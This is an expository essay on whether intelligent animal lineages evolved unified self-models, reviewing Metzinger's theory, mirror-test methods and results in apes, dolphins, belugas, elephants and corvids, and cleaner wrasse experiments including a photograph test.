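# Whether intelligent animal lineages evolved unified self-models

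## What it would mean for an animal to have a unified self-model

A self-model is a system's internal representation of itself (its body, actions, knowledge or past), which it uses to guide its behaviour. Humans have one, though they notice it mainly when it goes wrong, as when a person who has lost an arm still feels the arm in place. Researchers disagree about which other animals have self-models, how much these contain, and whether an animal's various representations of itself form a single model. In a unified self-model, these representations are joined, so that information about one part of the animal can be used to control the whole.

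Five lineages make good test cases: great apes, elephants, toothed whales (including dolphins and porpoises), crows and octopuses. Animals in all five solve unfamiliar problems, and they seem to have evolved that ability largely independently, from ancestors with small brains or hardly any brain at all. If animals in all five also evolved to represent themselves as single wholes, that trait is probably connected to intelligence. If any of the five lacks a unified self-model, then such a model is only one way of organising a capable animal. The essay *Why Octopuses Matter to Philosophy* suggests that the octopus may be an example of "intelligence without a unified self".

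### Metzinger's account of the self-model

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he argues that there are no selves, only organisms, some of which carry a model of themselves. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008), he writes that this model represents the system as a whole and helps regulate its interactions with its surroundings, above all by controlling the body.

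The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran treated a man, Philip, whose phantom left arm had felt frozen in place for years. Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in a box so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where his left hand would have been, and asked him to move both. Philip felt the missing arm move, but when he closed his eyes it froze again. Since there was no arm to change, the change must have been in his brain's representation of his body, which again responded to his intentions as long as he could see the reflection.

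The other example is a robot with four legs and eight motorised joints, which Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. They gave it very little information about its shape. The robot made a random movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated 15 candidate models of its body that could explain them. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, made it, and used the new data to improve the models. Once the models converged, the robot used the best one to work out a way of walking. When the engineers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and began to limp.

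Metzinger concludes from the robot that a self-model can be entirely unconscious. Even in people, he holds, only part of the self-model is conscious at any time, while the rest operates unconsciously. He also allows for consciousness without a self-model. The simplest form he describes, which he calls "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness", is the bare presence of a world with no self in it. So establishing that a crow has a self-model would not establish that it is conscious, or vice versa.

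Having a self-model should also be defined separately from intelligence. The robot had a self-model but could do little more than walk and limp. Metzinger thinks a self-model makes a system more intelligent because it supports planning and fast learning, but that is a hypothesis about animals and should not be part of the definition. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) criticize comparative psychologists for taking their list of intelligent abilities from human psychology. They ask why, if crows are "feathered apes", nobody wonders whether humans are wingless crows. We can avoid the worst of this problem by calling an animal intelligent to the extent that it flexibly solves unfamiliar problems in more than one kind of task.

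Barton and Barrett also have a deeper worry about representations as such. Researchers infer an animal's internal model from its behaviour because they cannot observe it directly, and behaviour that fits a representation usually fits some other explanation as well. This is one reason why disputes in the field last so long. The limping robot suggests a partial answer. When an animal's body changes through injury, growth or an added load, an animal that learned each activity separately should have to relearn each one, whereas an animal that draws on a shared model of its body should adjust several at once, including some it has not practised since the change. A sceptic could still find another explanation for such adjustments, but it would have to account for more of the animal's behaviour.

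Unlike the definition at the head of this section, Metzinger's requires a self-model to represent the system *as a whole*, so every self-model is unified by definition. This suits a theory of human experience, but it is too restrictive for comparing species, because an animal might represent its body in one way and its past in another without integrating the two. The weaker definition counts each of these representations as a self-model, and experiments can then test whether they are integrated.

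### Three senses of unity

"Unity" can mean that different parts of an animal's nervous system share information, that the animal has one representation of itself as a whole, or that it has one stream of experience. An animal can have some of these without the others.

Information sharing is the easiest to test. In some patients with epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that links the two halves of the brain. When an experimenter shows such a patient different things on the left and right, the patient names the thing on the right but draws the thing on the left if asked to draw with the left hand (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020, *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*). Information that reached one half of the brain was not available to the other. A simple version for animals is to train an animal on a task using one eye, then see whether it can do the task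 using the other.

An animal could have information about each part of itself without representing itself as a whole. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, point to the difficulty of distinguishing a red square and a blue circle from a red circle and a blue square. A brain could register all four features but not which colour goes with which shape. On their account, a system has joint access to two contents when their conjunction is available for reasoning and for the control of behaviour. Similarly, signals about limb position, hunger and a recent injury might all circulate freely in a nervous system that has no representation treating them as facts about one animal. Such a representation would be useful wherever a decision depends on the whole animal. For instance, whether an animal can squeeze through a gap depends on the size of its entire body, which no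 single sense organ measures.

An animal could represent itself as a whole even if information doesn't flow freely between its parts. For example, an octopus's central brain might hold a rough model of the entire animal while much of what the arms sense stays in the arms.

Unity can also concern experience. According to Bayne and Chalmers, two conscious states are unified in this sense when there is something it is like to be in both at once. They add that one could learn exactly what information a system can use to control its behaviour without being able to know what it is like to be that system. Behavioural tests therefore bear mainly on information sharing and on the representation of the whole animal. They also bear indirectly on experience, because in people access to information and experience nearly always go together, but this pattern in people is weak evidence about an octopus.

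Unity of experience also differs from self-awareness. Birch and colleagues score the two separately, so in principle an animal could have a single, well-integrated perspective while representing very little about itself. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* ties them more closely, because a sense of self relies on integrating information from the senses. Both positions can be right if integration is necessary but not sufficient for a self-model. The paper also suggests that crows and their relatives may be partly integrated, though it calls the evidence hardly conclusive. Unity may therefore be a matter of degree, and experiments should measure how much information is shared within the brain, and what kind.

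### Three claims that can fail separately

To say that intelligent lineages evolved unified self-models, and that this was no accident, is to make three claims.

One claim is that these animals represent themselves at all. How hard this is to establish depends on what counts as self-representation. As Birch and colleagues point out, any complex animal that moves about needs some way of telling the sensory changes it causes from those the world causes, or every turn of the head would look like a moving landscape. If that counts, the claim is true even of flies and is of little interest. It is more interesting if the animal must represent richer content, such as its body as an object with a size and a weight, the events it has caused, the limits of what it knows, and the things it did yesterday.

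A unified self-model also requires that the animal's self-representations be joined. An experiment can show this if information about one aspect of the animal changes what it does in a task that draws on another. Passing many tests is not enough, because a separate mechanism might be responsible for each pass.

The last claim is that these lineages evolved unified self-models because of their intelligence. This could be false even if the other two claims are true. Perhaps any animal needs a unified self-model to control its body, whether or not it is intelligent, or perhaps all vertebrates inherited one from an ancestor that was not intelligent.

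### Convergence, homology and the lineages compared

Two species may share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor, which biologists call homology, or because each lineage evolved it independently, which they call convergent evolution. Birds and bats inherited their forelimb bones from an early four-legged animal that could not fly, so a sparrow's wing and a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings.

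Brains, too, seem to combine inherited and convergent features. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which draws on brain sizes from almost 4,000 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, finds that birds and mammals separately enlarged their brains to about six and eight times the size expected for a reptile of the same weight. According to *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*, the region that functions in crows much as the prefrontal cortex does in mammals grows from a different part of the embryonic brain. Birds and mammals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, but their machinery for complex thought seems to have evolved separately. A self-model could likewise combine inherited parts with parts that evolved later in each lineage.

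The table compares the five intelligent lineages with two small-brained groups, insects and the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. If these two represent themselves as apes do, intelligence is unlikely to explain this kind of self-representation. The dates are rounded, and estimates for the oldest splits differ by tens of millions of years.

| Lineage | Last ancestor shared with humans | Neurons | One cognitive achievement |
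|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | 6 to 15 million years ago, depending on the species | Fewer than the 86 billion in a human brain | Anticipate where someone with a false belief about an object's location will look for it |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | 257 billion (African elephant) | Long-term memory |
| Toothed whales | 90 to 100 million years ago | No settled whole-brain figure | Bottlenose dolphins reportedly recognise themselves in mirrors |
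| Crows | More than 300 million years ago | No total given; songbird brains hold about twice as many as primate brains of similar size | Ravens equal chimpanzees on a test of self-control |
| Octopuses | About 600 million years ago | About 500 million, more than half of them in the arms | Modify their shelters and carry them about |
| Cleaner wrasse | About 430 million years ago | No settled figure; small brain | Some memory for particular past events |
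| Insects | About 600 million years ago | About 1 million (bees, cockroaches) | Paper wasps tell one another apart by face |

Neuron counts are a poor guide to intelligence. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but *The elephant brain in numbers* locates 97.5% of them in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, about a third of the human figure. Crows have more neurons than their brain size suggests because, as *Bird brains* explains, birds pack small neurons very densely. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* judges the link between neuron counts and cognitive performance too noisy to predict behaviour from. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, octopuses have about 500 times as many neurons as insects, a difference large enough to be meaningful, but its exact significance is unclear.

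The achievements also vary in quality. The raven result is clear-cut. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports a task in which an animal must reach food in a transparent cylinder through the open end instead of going straight at the wall. Ravens and chimpanzees both scored 100%, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times larger. The ape entry comes from Barton and Barrett, and the octopus entry from Mather (2022), *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*. The wrasse and wasp entries come from Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. The dolphin entry is a problem because self-recognition is part of what is in dispute, so it cannot also count as independent evidence of intelligence. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, the source of the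 elephant entry, lists better grounds for including toothed whales: very large brains, long lives, prolonged care of the young and complex societies.

Apes, elephants and whales are all placental mammals and inherited the same basic brain plan, so the five lineages are not five independent trials. Agreement among these three is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between any of them and a crow, and agreement with an octopus is the strongest evidence.

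### What would count as an answer

Confirming all three claims would require positive results from crows and octopuses as well as mammals, on more than one aspect of the self. Some experiments would have to show that information about one aspect changes behaviour that depends on another. Less capable relatives of these animals, along with the wrasse and the insects, would also have to do clearly worse on tests that suit their senses and interests.

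Several findings could support a negative answer. If an octopus solved hard problems while information about one arm demonstrably failed to reach the control of the others, even when the animal would have benefited from using it, then intelligence would not require a unified self-model. That case alone would not show whether apes have one. If the wrasse or the bee turned out to have the same kind of unified self-model as the ape, the claim about intelligence would fail, but the other two claims could still be true.

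Failing a test is weak evidence that an animal lacks a unified self-model. The animal may fail because it sees poorly, or because it does not care about a mark placed on its head. If a species' failures can be explained in these ways, and its passes could be explained by a mechanism simpler than a unified self-model, the question remains open for that species. It also remains open if an animal passes one test of body knowledge and another of memory, but nobody has tested whether the two are connected.

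## The mirror test in apes, dolphins, elephants and crows

The best-known test of whether an animal represents itself uses a mirror. An experimenter marks the animal somewhere it can see only by reflection, then watches whether it touches or scrapes that spot. An animal that does so has used the reflection to find a place on its own skin. The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the procedure in 1970. Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), a history of the test, reports that the developmental psychologist Beulah Amsterdam independently tried the same idea on infants at about the same time, by dabbing rouge on their noses.

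### Procedure and controls

The experimenter begins by leaving the animal with the mirror for anywhere from a few hours to hundreds of hours. Most animals at first behave as if they had met a stranger. They threaten it, court it or look for it behind the glass, and many species never progress beyond this stage. In others this social behaviour fades and some individuals start contingency testing. They make odd, repetitive movements, such as nodding or waggling the head, apparently to check whether the image moves too. The last stage is self-directed behaviour, in which the animal uses the mirror to examine parts of its body it cannot otherwise see, such as the inside of its mouth.

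Mildener, Buchman and colleagues take this progression as evidence that the animal is reinterpreting the image (*Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, 2026). But the stages can be hard to tell apart. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that an animal repeating a movement at a mirror may just be stuck in a loop, trying to match an image that keeps moving because the animal does (*Through the looking glass*, 2022).

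Once the animal shows self-directed behaviour, the experimenter applies the mark. The animal could touch the marked spot for several reasons other than self-recognition, and each control rules out one of them.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic | Marks the animal while it is unconscious | The animal noticed someone marking it |
| Sham mark | Applies an invisible mark with the same feel and smell | The animal felt or smelled the mark |
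| No-mirror control | Watches the marked animal without a mirror, or with a dull plate in its place | The animal touches that spot anyway |
| Visible mark | Marks a place the animal can see directly, such as a wrist or the belly | The animal failed because it does not care about marks |
| Blind scoring | Has someone score the video without knowing the condition | The observer saw what they expected to see |

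Without the no-mirror control, two gorillas in one experiment would have seemed to pass the test. Both touched the mark on their brow in front of the mirror, but they touched it about as often when there was no mirror. Researchers often leave out the visible mark, the only control that protects against wrongly failing an animal.

### Apes

Gallup gave mirrors to four wild-born chimpanzees, each housed alone. They threatened the reflection at first, but within a few days they were grooming in front of it and picking food from their teeth. He then anaesthetised them and put an odourless red dye on one eyebrow and one ear of each. When they woke, he watched them first without the mirror and then with it. All four touched the dye, and one brought its fingers to its nose to smell them. Gallup repeated the experiment with three species of macaque, which kept treating the reflection as a stranger.

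A pass rate of four out of four is unusually high for chimpanzees. Povinelli and colleagues (1993) tested 92 chimpanzees and saw clear self-exploration at the mirror in only 21, with weak signs in another nine. About half of the 21 then passed the mark test. Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) report these figures in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* and add that about 75% of young adults between 8 and 15 showed evidence of self-recognition, compared with a considerably smaller share of younger and older animals. Orangutans and bonobos have also given fairly clear positive results, while the evidence from gibbons is mixed.

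The gorilla results are the most puzzling. In 1981 Suarez and Gallup gave four gorillas 80 hours with a mirror, then marked their faces and wrists under anaesthetic. The gorillas took an interest in the wrist marks but never touched the face marks, so indifference to paint cannot explain the failure. Other gorillas have passed. Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, reviewed 21 studies. Fifteen included a mark test, and eight of those reported that a gorilla touched the mark. They scored each study on up to 15 points of methodology. Methods improved over the decades, but studies with better methods did not report more positive results, so technique alone does not seem to explain the disagreement.

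Murray and colleagues suggest that gorillas in general do not show compelling evidence of self-recognition. It matters here that Gallup, one of the three reviewers, argued for decades that only humans and some great apes have this ability. Kohda and colleagues interpret the same record as a false negative. Gorillas normally avoid looking one another in the face, so they may never look straight at their reflection long enough to learn what it is. Koko, a gorilla reared by humans, did not have this habit, and she passed. The explanation fits Koko well, but it relies heavily on her case, and the published evidence about her mirror behaviour is largely anecdotal.

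### Dolphins and belugas

A dolphin cannot touch a mark on its own head, so experimenters watch whether it turns the marked part of its body towards the mirror. This is harder to interpret than touching, because dolphins twist and turn in front of mirrors anyway.

Reiss and Marino (2001), in *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin*, made the first strong claim that dolphins recognise themselves in mirrors. They tested two males at the New York Aquarium, whom the reporter Will Dunham named as Presley, aged 13, and Tab, aged 17. They marked the dolphins with black ink, sham-marked them with a pen full of water, or left them unmarked. The dolphins swam to a reflective wall and exposed the inked areas to it. According to Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images*, they ignored sham marks until they had worn real ones, but afterwards went to the mirror to look for sham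 marks too. Reiss and Marino took this as a sign of self-aware curiosity. It suggests that the dolphins connected a touch on the skin with a place to look in the mirror. But the later sham marks no longer worked as a control, because they had the same effect as real ones.

Critics objected that the study lacked suitable controls and relied on judgement to decide which movements were "self-directed". In *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins*, Morrison and Reiss (2018) followed two young dolphins for three years and reported that both recognised themselves, but the objection about judgement applied to their work too.

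Loth and colleagues designed an experiment to get round this problem. They put dye around both eyes of four dolphins, sometimes yellow on one side and transparent on the other, sometimes transparent on both. The two dyes felt the same, so a dolphin could find out which side was yellow only by using the mirror. The researchers measured how long each eye faced the mirror rather than interpreting the animal's movements. Three of the four dolphins spent longer at the mirror when they had a yellow mark. The three males habitually swam anticlockwise, which turned their right side to the mirror, but this preference reversed when the yellow mark was on the left. Darwin, the one dolphin that did not use the mirror, went to the water surface and turned his marked side towards it.

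A dolphin might do all this because it finds a yellow mark interesting and wants to keep it in view. To check, the researchers timed how long two of the dolphins looked at a marked companion through a net. They did not look longer when the mark was yellow than when it was transparent. The study is the best evidence of self-recognition in any whale or dolphin, although it included only four animals.

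The beluga results are much weaker. Mildener and colleagues published them in May 2026, using 2001 recordings of four females at the New York Aquarium. Two of the whales, one of which may have had cataracts, rarely approached the mirror. The other two, Natasha and her daughter Maris, began to show self-directed behaviour in their second session, mostly blowing bubbles and biting them while facing the mirror. Maris showed such behaviour 68 times at the mirror and never at the transparent control panel. Natasha showed it 35 times at the mirror and four times at the panel.

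The researchers then marked each whale in about 15 sessions. Maris never passed. Natasha passed once, in her third test, when she had a mark behind her right ear. She pressed that area against the mirror on six of nine laps of the pool, and that area faced the mirror for 187 of the 220 seconds (85%) she spent there. Before she was marked that day, it faced the mirror 35% of the time, but she spent only 23 seconds there. She had also tended to view the mirror with her right eye in earlier sessions, so part of the effect may be habit.

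The marked whale went to the mirror in only six of the 28 usable tests, three with Natasha and three with Maris. The single pass should therefore be counted against six opportunities rather than 28, which makes it look less like chance. Another difficulty is that the researchers filmed the whales through a mirror that was transparent from the back. Loth and colleagues found in a pilot study that dolphins could sometimes see through such mirrors into the room behind, and that the behaviour other researchers call self-directed seemed to be associated with this type of mirror. The beluga team kept the enclosure behind the mirror dark, which should have reduced the problem.

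### Elephants and other mammals

The claim about elephants comes from *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006). The researchers put a large mirror in the enclosure of three females at the Bronx Zoo, and all three looked inside their mouths and studied their ears (Los Angeles Times, *But do they all think they’re fat?*). The researchers then painted a visible white X on one side of each elephant's head and, on the other, a sham X in paint that smelled and felt the same but showed only under ultraviolet light. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the visible X with her trunk and ignored the sham (HeraldNet, *Elephants demonstrate rare ability to recognize their reflection*). The other two, Maxine and Patty, touched neither mark in two attempts.

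Happy's test was a good one, since if she had been responding to the smell or feel of the paint, she should have touched both sides of her head. But she is the only elephant to have passed, and when the researchers retested her two months later she ignored the mark. An earlier study of two other elephants found no self-recognition, although *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* notes that both could use a mirror to find food. Elephants cover themselves in mud to keep cool, so they may have little reason to remove a spot of paint. Gallup called the evidence "compelling" in 2006, but by 2020 he and James Anderson argued that the only conclusive evidence came from chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans.

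In *If horses had toes*, Baragli, Scopa and colleagues (2021) claim that horses recognize themselves in mirrors, but their evidence is a difference between group averages. This is harder to interpret than a pass by a particular animal, because it does not show that any one horse used the mirror to find its own mark.

### Crows and their relatives

Birds matter more than any of these mammals to the question of independent evolution, and for a few years the magpie result looked decisive. Prior and colleagues tested five hand-raised magpies. They stuck a small spot on each bird's throat, either coloured or a black that was almost invisible against the feathers, and put either a mirror or a dull plate in the cage. Each bird went through all four combinations twice. Two, Gerti and Goldie, directed significantly more movements at the spot when it was coloured and the mirror was present, and they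 stopped once they had removed it. In an extra test, Gerti made five such movements per trial with the mirror and none without it. None of the birds pecked at the reflection of the mark.

In 2020 Soler and colleagues tried to repeat the original magpie experiment with eight birds, and none passed. They used a similar procedure, with coloured stickers on the throat and about as much time with the mirror beforehand, but their magpies were caught in the wild. Studies of house crows also disagree. Buniyaadi and colleagues reported in 2019 that four of six crows passed, but Parishar and colleagues later tested five and found no passes (*Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*).

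The most careful work on this family is *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested ten ravens and six azure-winged magpies and compared them with carrion crows from an earlier study. They trained the birds to accept the touch of a brush and painted on food colouring, instead of holding them down to attach a sticker. No bird touched the mark, but when the researchers painted the same colouring on a part of the body the birds could see directly, they went for it after about half a minute on average. The ravens also stayed longer at the mirror with a coloured mark than with a sham one, so they had probably noticed the colour, perhaps as a spot on another raven.

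Vanhooland and colleagues also list the earlier mark tests on this family. Grouped by species, the results are as follows.

| Species | Birds that passed | Type of mark |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasian magpie | 2 of 5, then 0 of 8 | Sticker |
| Indian house crow | 4 of 6, then 0 of 5 | Sticker |
| Clark's nutcracker | 1 of 10 | Sticker |
| Jackdaw | 0 of 9 | Sticker |
| California scrub jay | 0 of 7 | Sticker |
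| Hooded crow | 0 of 6 | Square of newsprint |
| Carrion crow | 0 of 12 and 0 of 7 | Chalk; food colouring |
| Raven | 0 of 10 | Food colouring |
| Azure-winged magpie | 0 of 7 and 0 of 6 | Vegetable powder; food colouring |

In total, seven of the 98 birds passed. All seven were among the 56 birds wearing stickers or paper, and none were among the 42 marked with colouring, chalk or powder. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, had already raised doubts about using stickers on birds. The obvious concern is that a bird can feel them. Feeling the sticker cannot fully explain the behaviour of Gerti and Goldie, who wore the same kind of sticker in every condition and went for it mainly when they could see it. It also fits poorly with the house crow results, since the birds that all failed wore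 the heavier stickers. But a slight itch might draw a bird's attention to a mark that it then sees in the mirror, and the existing studies do not rule this out.

Later work has not shown that crows as a group recognise themselves in mirrors, although two magpies and four house crows have passed the test. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, from 2023, counts three positive reports in the crow family and describes claims of self-recognition in birds as highly debated. Outside it, keas, Goffin's cockatoos and great tits have also given negative results.

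### How often a capable animal would fail

Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, complain that most mirror studies have used very small samples. The effect of this on failures is easy to work out. Kohda and colleagues estimate that even in apes, elephants and magpies only about 30% to 40% of individuals pass. Suppose that 35% of animals that can recognise themselves touch the mark when tested. Each capable animal then has a 65% chance of failing, and the chance that all *n* of them fail is 0.65 multiplied by itself *n* times:

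- with three animals, 0.65³ ≈ 0.27, or 27%
- with five animals, 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12, or 12%
- with ten animals, 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

So if five house crows all fail, their species may well still recognise itself. The failure of ten ravens is harder to explain away, particularly since they removed marks they could see directly. The eight magpies are an intermediate case, because if their species can recognise itself, all eight would fail about 3% of the time at the assumed rate, but 17% of the time if only 20% of capable birds touch the mark.

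The same kind of arithmetic applies to the failed replications. Across both magpie studies, two of 13 birds passed. If the birds in the two laboratories were equally likely to pass, both passes would fall in the group of five about 13% of the time, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. For house crows, all four passes would fall in the group of six only about 5% of the time. Some difference between the two house crow experiments probably affected the results, but nobody knows which one.

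The calculation treats each animal's failure as independent of the others, so it overstates the evidence from large samples. Animals in one study usually share a cage design, a history and a type of mark. If they don't care about the mark, all of them will fail, however many there are. Kohda's group found, for example, that cleaner wrasse scrape off a brown mark but ignore a blue or green one. Animals can also fail when they do care about the mark. When experimenters put chocolate cream on marmosets, which love it, the marmosets tried to eat it off the reflection. That failure is far more informative than an untouched spot of paint, because the animals showed that they cared about the mark and where they thought it was.

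The mirror test may also rely on the wrong sense for some animals. Dogs are much more interested in smells than in their reflections. The scent equivalent of a marked reflection would be a dog's own odour with something foreign added, and a dog that knows its own smell should investigate the change. Kohda and colleagues report that dogs pass what they call a "supposedly olfactory version" of the test, and that wolves may do so too. Their caution seems right, because a dog could sniff longer at an altered sample just because a familiar smell has become strange, without treating the change as a fact about its own body. The sniffing test also doesn't require the dog to act on its own body, as the mirror test does.

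### Matching felt movement to seen movement

Gallup thought that an animal that recognised itself in a mirror could also think about itself in the past and the future, and could understand that others have minds. If he was right, passing the mirror test would be strong evidence of a unified self-model. Vanhooland and colleagues cite a study that gives this view a little support, in which chimpanzees with signs of self-recognition also did better on social reasoning tasks. But more curious or attentive chimpanzees might do better on both, so the correlation does not show that one ability draws on the other.

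In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a much simpler explanation of how animals pass the mirror test. An animal feels its arm go up and sees the figure in the mirror raise an arm at the same moment. After enough of this, it learns that the figure's movements correspond to its own, a process researchers call kinaesthetic-visual matching. When it sees a mark on the figure's brow, it reaches for its own brow. In his account, the animal needs no stored picture of its face and no idea of itself as an individual with a past.

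Shumpei Sogawa, one of Kohda's colleagues, objects that an animal would seem to need a concept of itself before it could recognise the movements as *its own*. The walking robot in the previous section is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, since it learned its body's shape from its own movements without anything we would call a self-concept.

Training experiments help show what animals that fail the mark test lack. Macaques had almost always failed it, even after long exposure to mirrors. Chang and colleagues (2017) trained rhesus monkeys to reach for a spot of light on a board beside them that they could see only in a mirror. To do this, the monkeys had to learn how a position seen in the mirror corresponded to a felt position of the hand. When the researchers later marked the monkeys' faces, the monkeys touched the marks. They also began, without training, to use the mirror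 to look at parts of their bodies they could not normally see.

Training can also produce a misleading pass. In 1981 B. F. Skinner and his colleagues rewarded three pigeons for using a mirror to find and peck at spots on the walls of their enclosure. The pigeons then pecked at spots on their own chests, which a bib hid from direct view. A later team could not replicate the result. Gallup compared the training to teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, and pointed out that the pigeons never used the mirror to explore the rest of their bodies. The macaques did, so their case is stronger.

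The most likely explanation is that the macaques could already represent their bodies well enough to pass, and that training taught them to connect their bodies with their reflections. Something similar may have happened with a gorilla called Mopie. He failed a series of mark tests at 22, but passed at 25 after trainers taught him to remove dots from his enclosure and from himself. If this is right, failing a mirror test often shows only that an animal has not learned how mirrors work.

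Passes, too, therefore show less than Gallup claimed, but they are still evidence about unity. Even on Mitchell's reading, an animal that touches the mark has combined what it sees in the mirror with what it feels of its own posture, and used the result to guide a hand, trunk or foot. So its representation of its body joins sight and bodily feeling, but a pass gives no reason to think that this representation is also joined to the animal's memory or to its knowledge of what it knows.

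Experimenters could test Mitchell's explanation with photographs. A photograph does not move when the animal does, so an animal that recognises itself in one cannot be matching movements at that moment. The classic studies of apes, dolphins, elephants and magpies all used mirrors, but Kohda's group has run the photograph test on the cleaner wrasse.

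## Cleaner wrasse: a small fish that passes the mirror test

The cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) is a parasite-eating reef fish of the Indian and Pacific Oceans. It grows to about 15 centimetres and has a brain of average size for a wrasse of its weight. Since 2019, Masanori Kohda's laboratory in Osaka has reported that the fish passes the mark test, and more reliably than chimpanzees do. Critics have offered simpler explanations of the fish's behaviour, and most of the laboratory's later experiments address one of these.

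### The first result

The wrasse suits the mark test because of how it feeds. It mainly eats gnathiid isopods, crustaceans one or two millimetres long that look like brown dots on the skin of other fish, so it is good at noticing small marks and has a reason to care about them. It has no hands, but like many fish it scrapes itself against rocks or sand to remove parasites. Its feeding habits also make its response easier to interpret. A wrasse bites parasites it sees on other fish, so if it took its reflection for another fish, it should peck at the mirror.

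*If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (Kohda, Hotta and colleagues, 2019) describes tests on ten wild-caught fish. Seven attacked the mirror at first. Over the next few days the attacks died away, and the fish began to behave oddly in front of the mirror, for example by approaching it upside down. The researchers interpreted this as contingency testing, partly because the fish never did it in front of another fish behind glass.

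The researchers then injected a dot of coloured plastic under the skin of eight fish, four on the head and four on the throat. The head marks were uninformative because the fish sometimes scraped their faces anyway. Three of the four fish with throat marks scraped their throats, 37 times in total, when the mark was brown and they could see the mirror. They did not scrape their throats when the mark was transparent or when a sheet covered the mirror. Judging by the individual results, the fish that scraped most often was one of the three that had shown little aggression and hardly any contingency testing. Either fish can pass the mark test without contingency testing, or the researchers looked for it at the wrong time.

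Kohda and his colleagues thought it more likely that the wrasse treats its reflection as part of its own body than that it is self-aware. They also argued that if the same behaviour counts as self-awareness in a chimpanzee, it has to count in a fish. Reviewers disagreed about the paper, and the journal published it alongside a critical commentary.

### Whether the fish feels the mark

In his commentary *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal objected mainly that an injected mark probably hurts or itches. The transparent mark showed that the feeling alone does not make the fish scrape, but the feeling combined with the sight of a spot might. Similarly, rhesus macaques ignore painted marks but use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in their heads. De Waal also pointed out that many fish scrape as a stereotyped act, and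 that the wrasse may do so after mistaking its reflection for another fish with a parasite. He placed the wrasse at the level of monkeys, below apes.

Gallup and Anderson raised the same worry about the injection in 2020. They wanted more animals to pass, preferably in more than one laboratory, and asked for simple controls such as moving the mirror. Two macaques that had stopped threatening their reflections started again when the mirror was moved to another side of the cage, so they had only learned to ignore a "monkey" in a particular place.

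Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) responded with a series of experiments in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. New members of the laboratory repeated the original test on eight fish, and all eight scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and could see the mirror. Six more fish did the same in a second experiment, bringing the total to 14 out of 14. These six also received a blue mark and a green mark, in varying order. All the marks were made of the same plastic and placed in the same spot, so they should have felt the same, but no fish scraped a blue or green one.

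To see how wrasse react to an irritating mark, the researchers injected six other fish about three millimetres deep instead of less than one. These fish scraped about 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and 2.75 times with one. The 14 fish with ordinary brown marks never scraped their throats while the mirror was covered, so the ordinary mark seems not to itch, or not enough to make a fish scrape.

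The best reply to de Waal is an experiment with three pairs of marked fish that could see each other through glass. Each fish might have felt its own mark and could see a similar one on its partner. If that were enough to make fish scrape their throats, these fish should have done so, but none of the six did in two hours. Unlike the macaques, six fish also stayed peaceful when the researchers moved the mirror. That result is less informative, because a fish that had grown used to its reflection as a particular "neighbour" might tolerate it anywhere.

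The colour result also shows how easily the mirror test can give a false negative. If the researchers had used only green marks, they would have concluded that cleaner wrasse cannot recognise themselves.

### The photograph experiment

None of these controls ruled out movement matching, Mitchell's proposal that an animal passes by noticing that the figure in the mirror moves when it does. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the fish with photographs, which have no movements to match. If a fish treats a photograph of itself differently from one of a stranger, it must remember what it looks like.

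The experiment relied on the fact that wrasse attack strangers. The researchers photographed ten fish that had never seen a mirror, then showed each one a life-sized picture of itself and one of a stranger for five minutes each. The fish attacked both about equally. They then lived with a mirror for a week, and all ten passed the mark test. Afterwards the researchers showed each fish four pictures, including two that digitally joined one fish's face to another's body. The researchers flipped the pictures of the fish's own face to match its reflection.

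| Face in the picture | Body in the picture | Attacks in 5 minutes, before the mirror | Attacks in 5 minutes, after the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Own | Stranger's | Not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's | Own | Not tested | 19.0 |
| Stranger's | Stranger's | 26.6 | 20.2 |

Whether the fish attacked a picture depended almost entirely on the face. They attacked their own body with a stranger's face, but showed little aggression towards a stranger's body with their own face. When they were aggressive towards their own face, they mostly rushed at the picture in the first 20 seconds, without the bumping and biting they directed at strangers.

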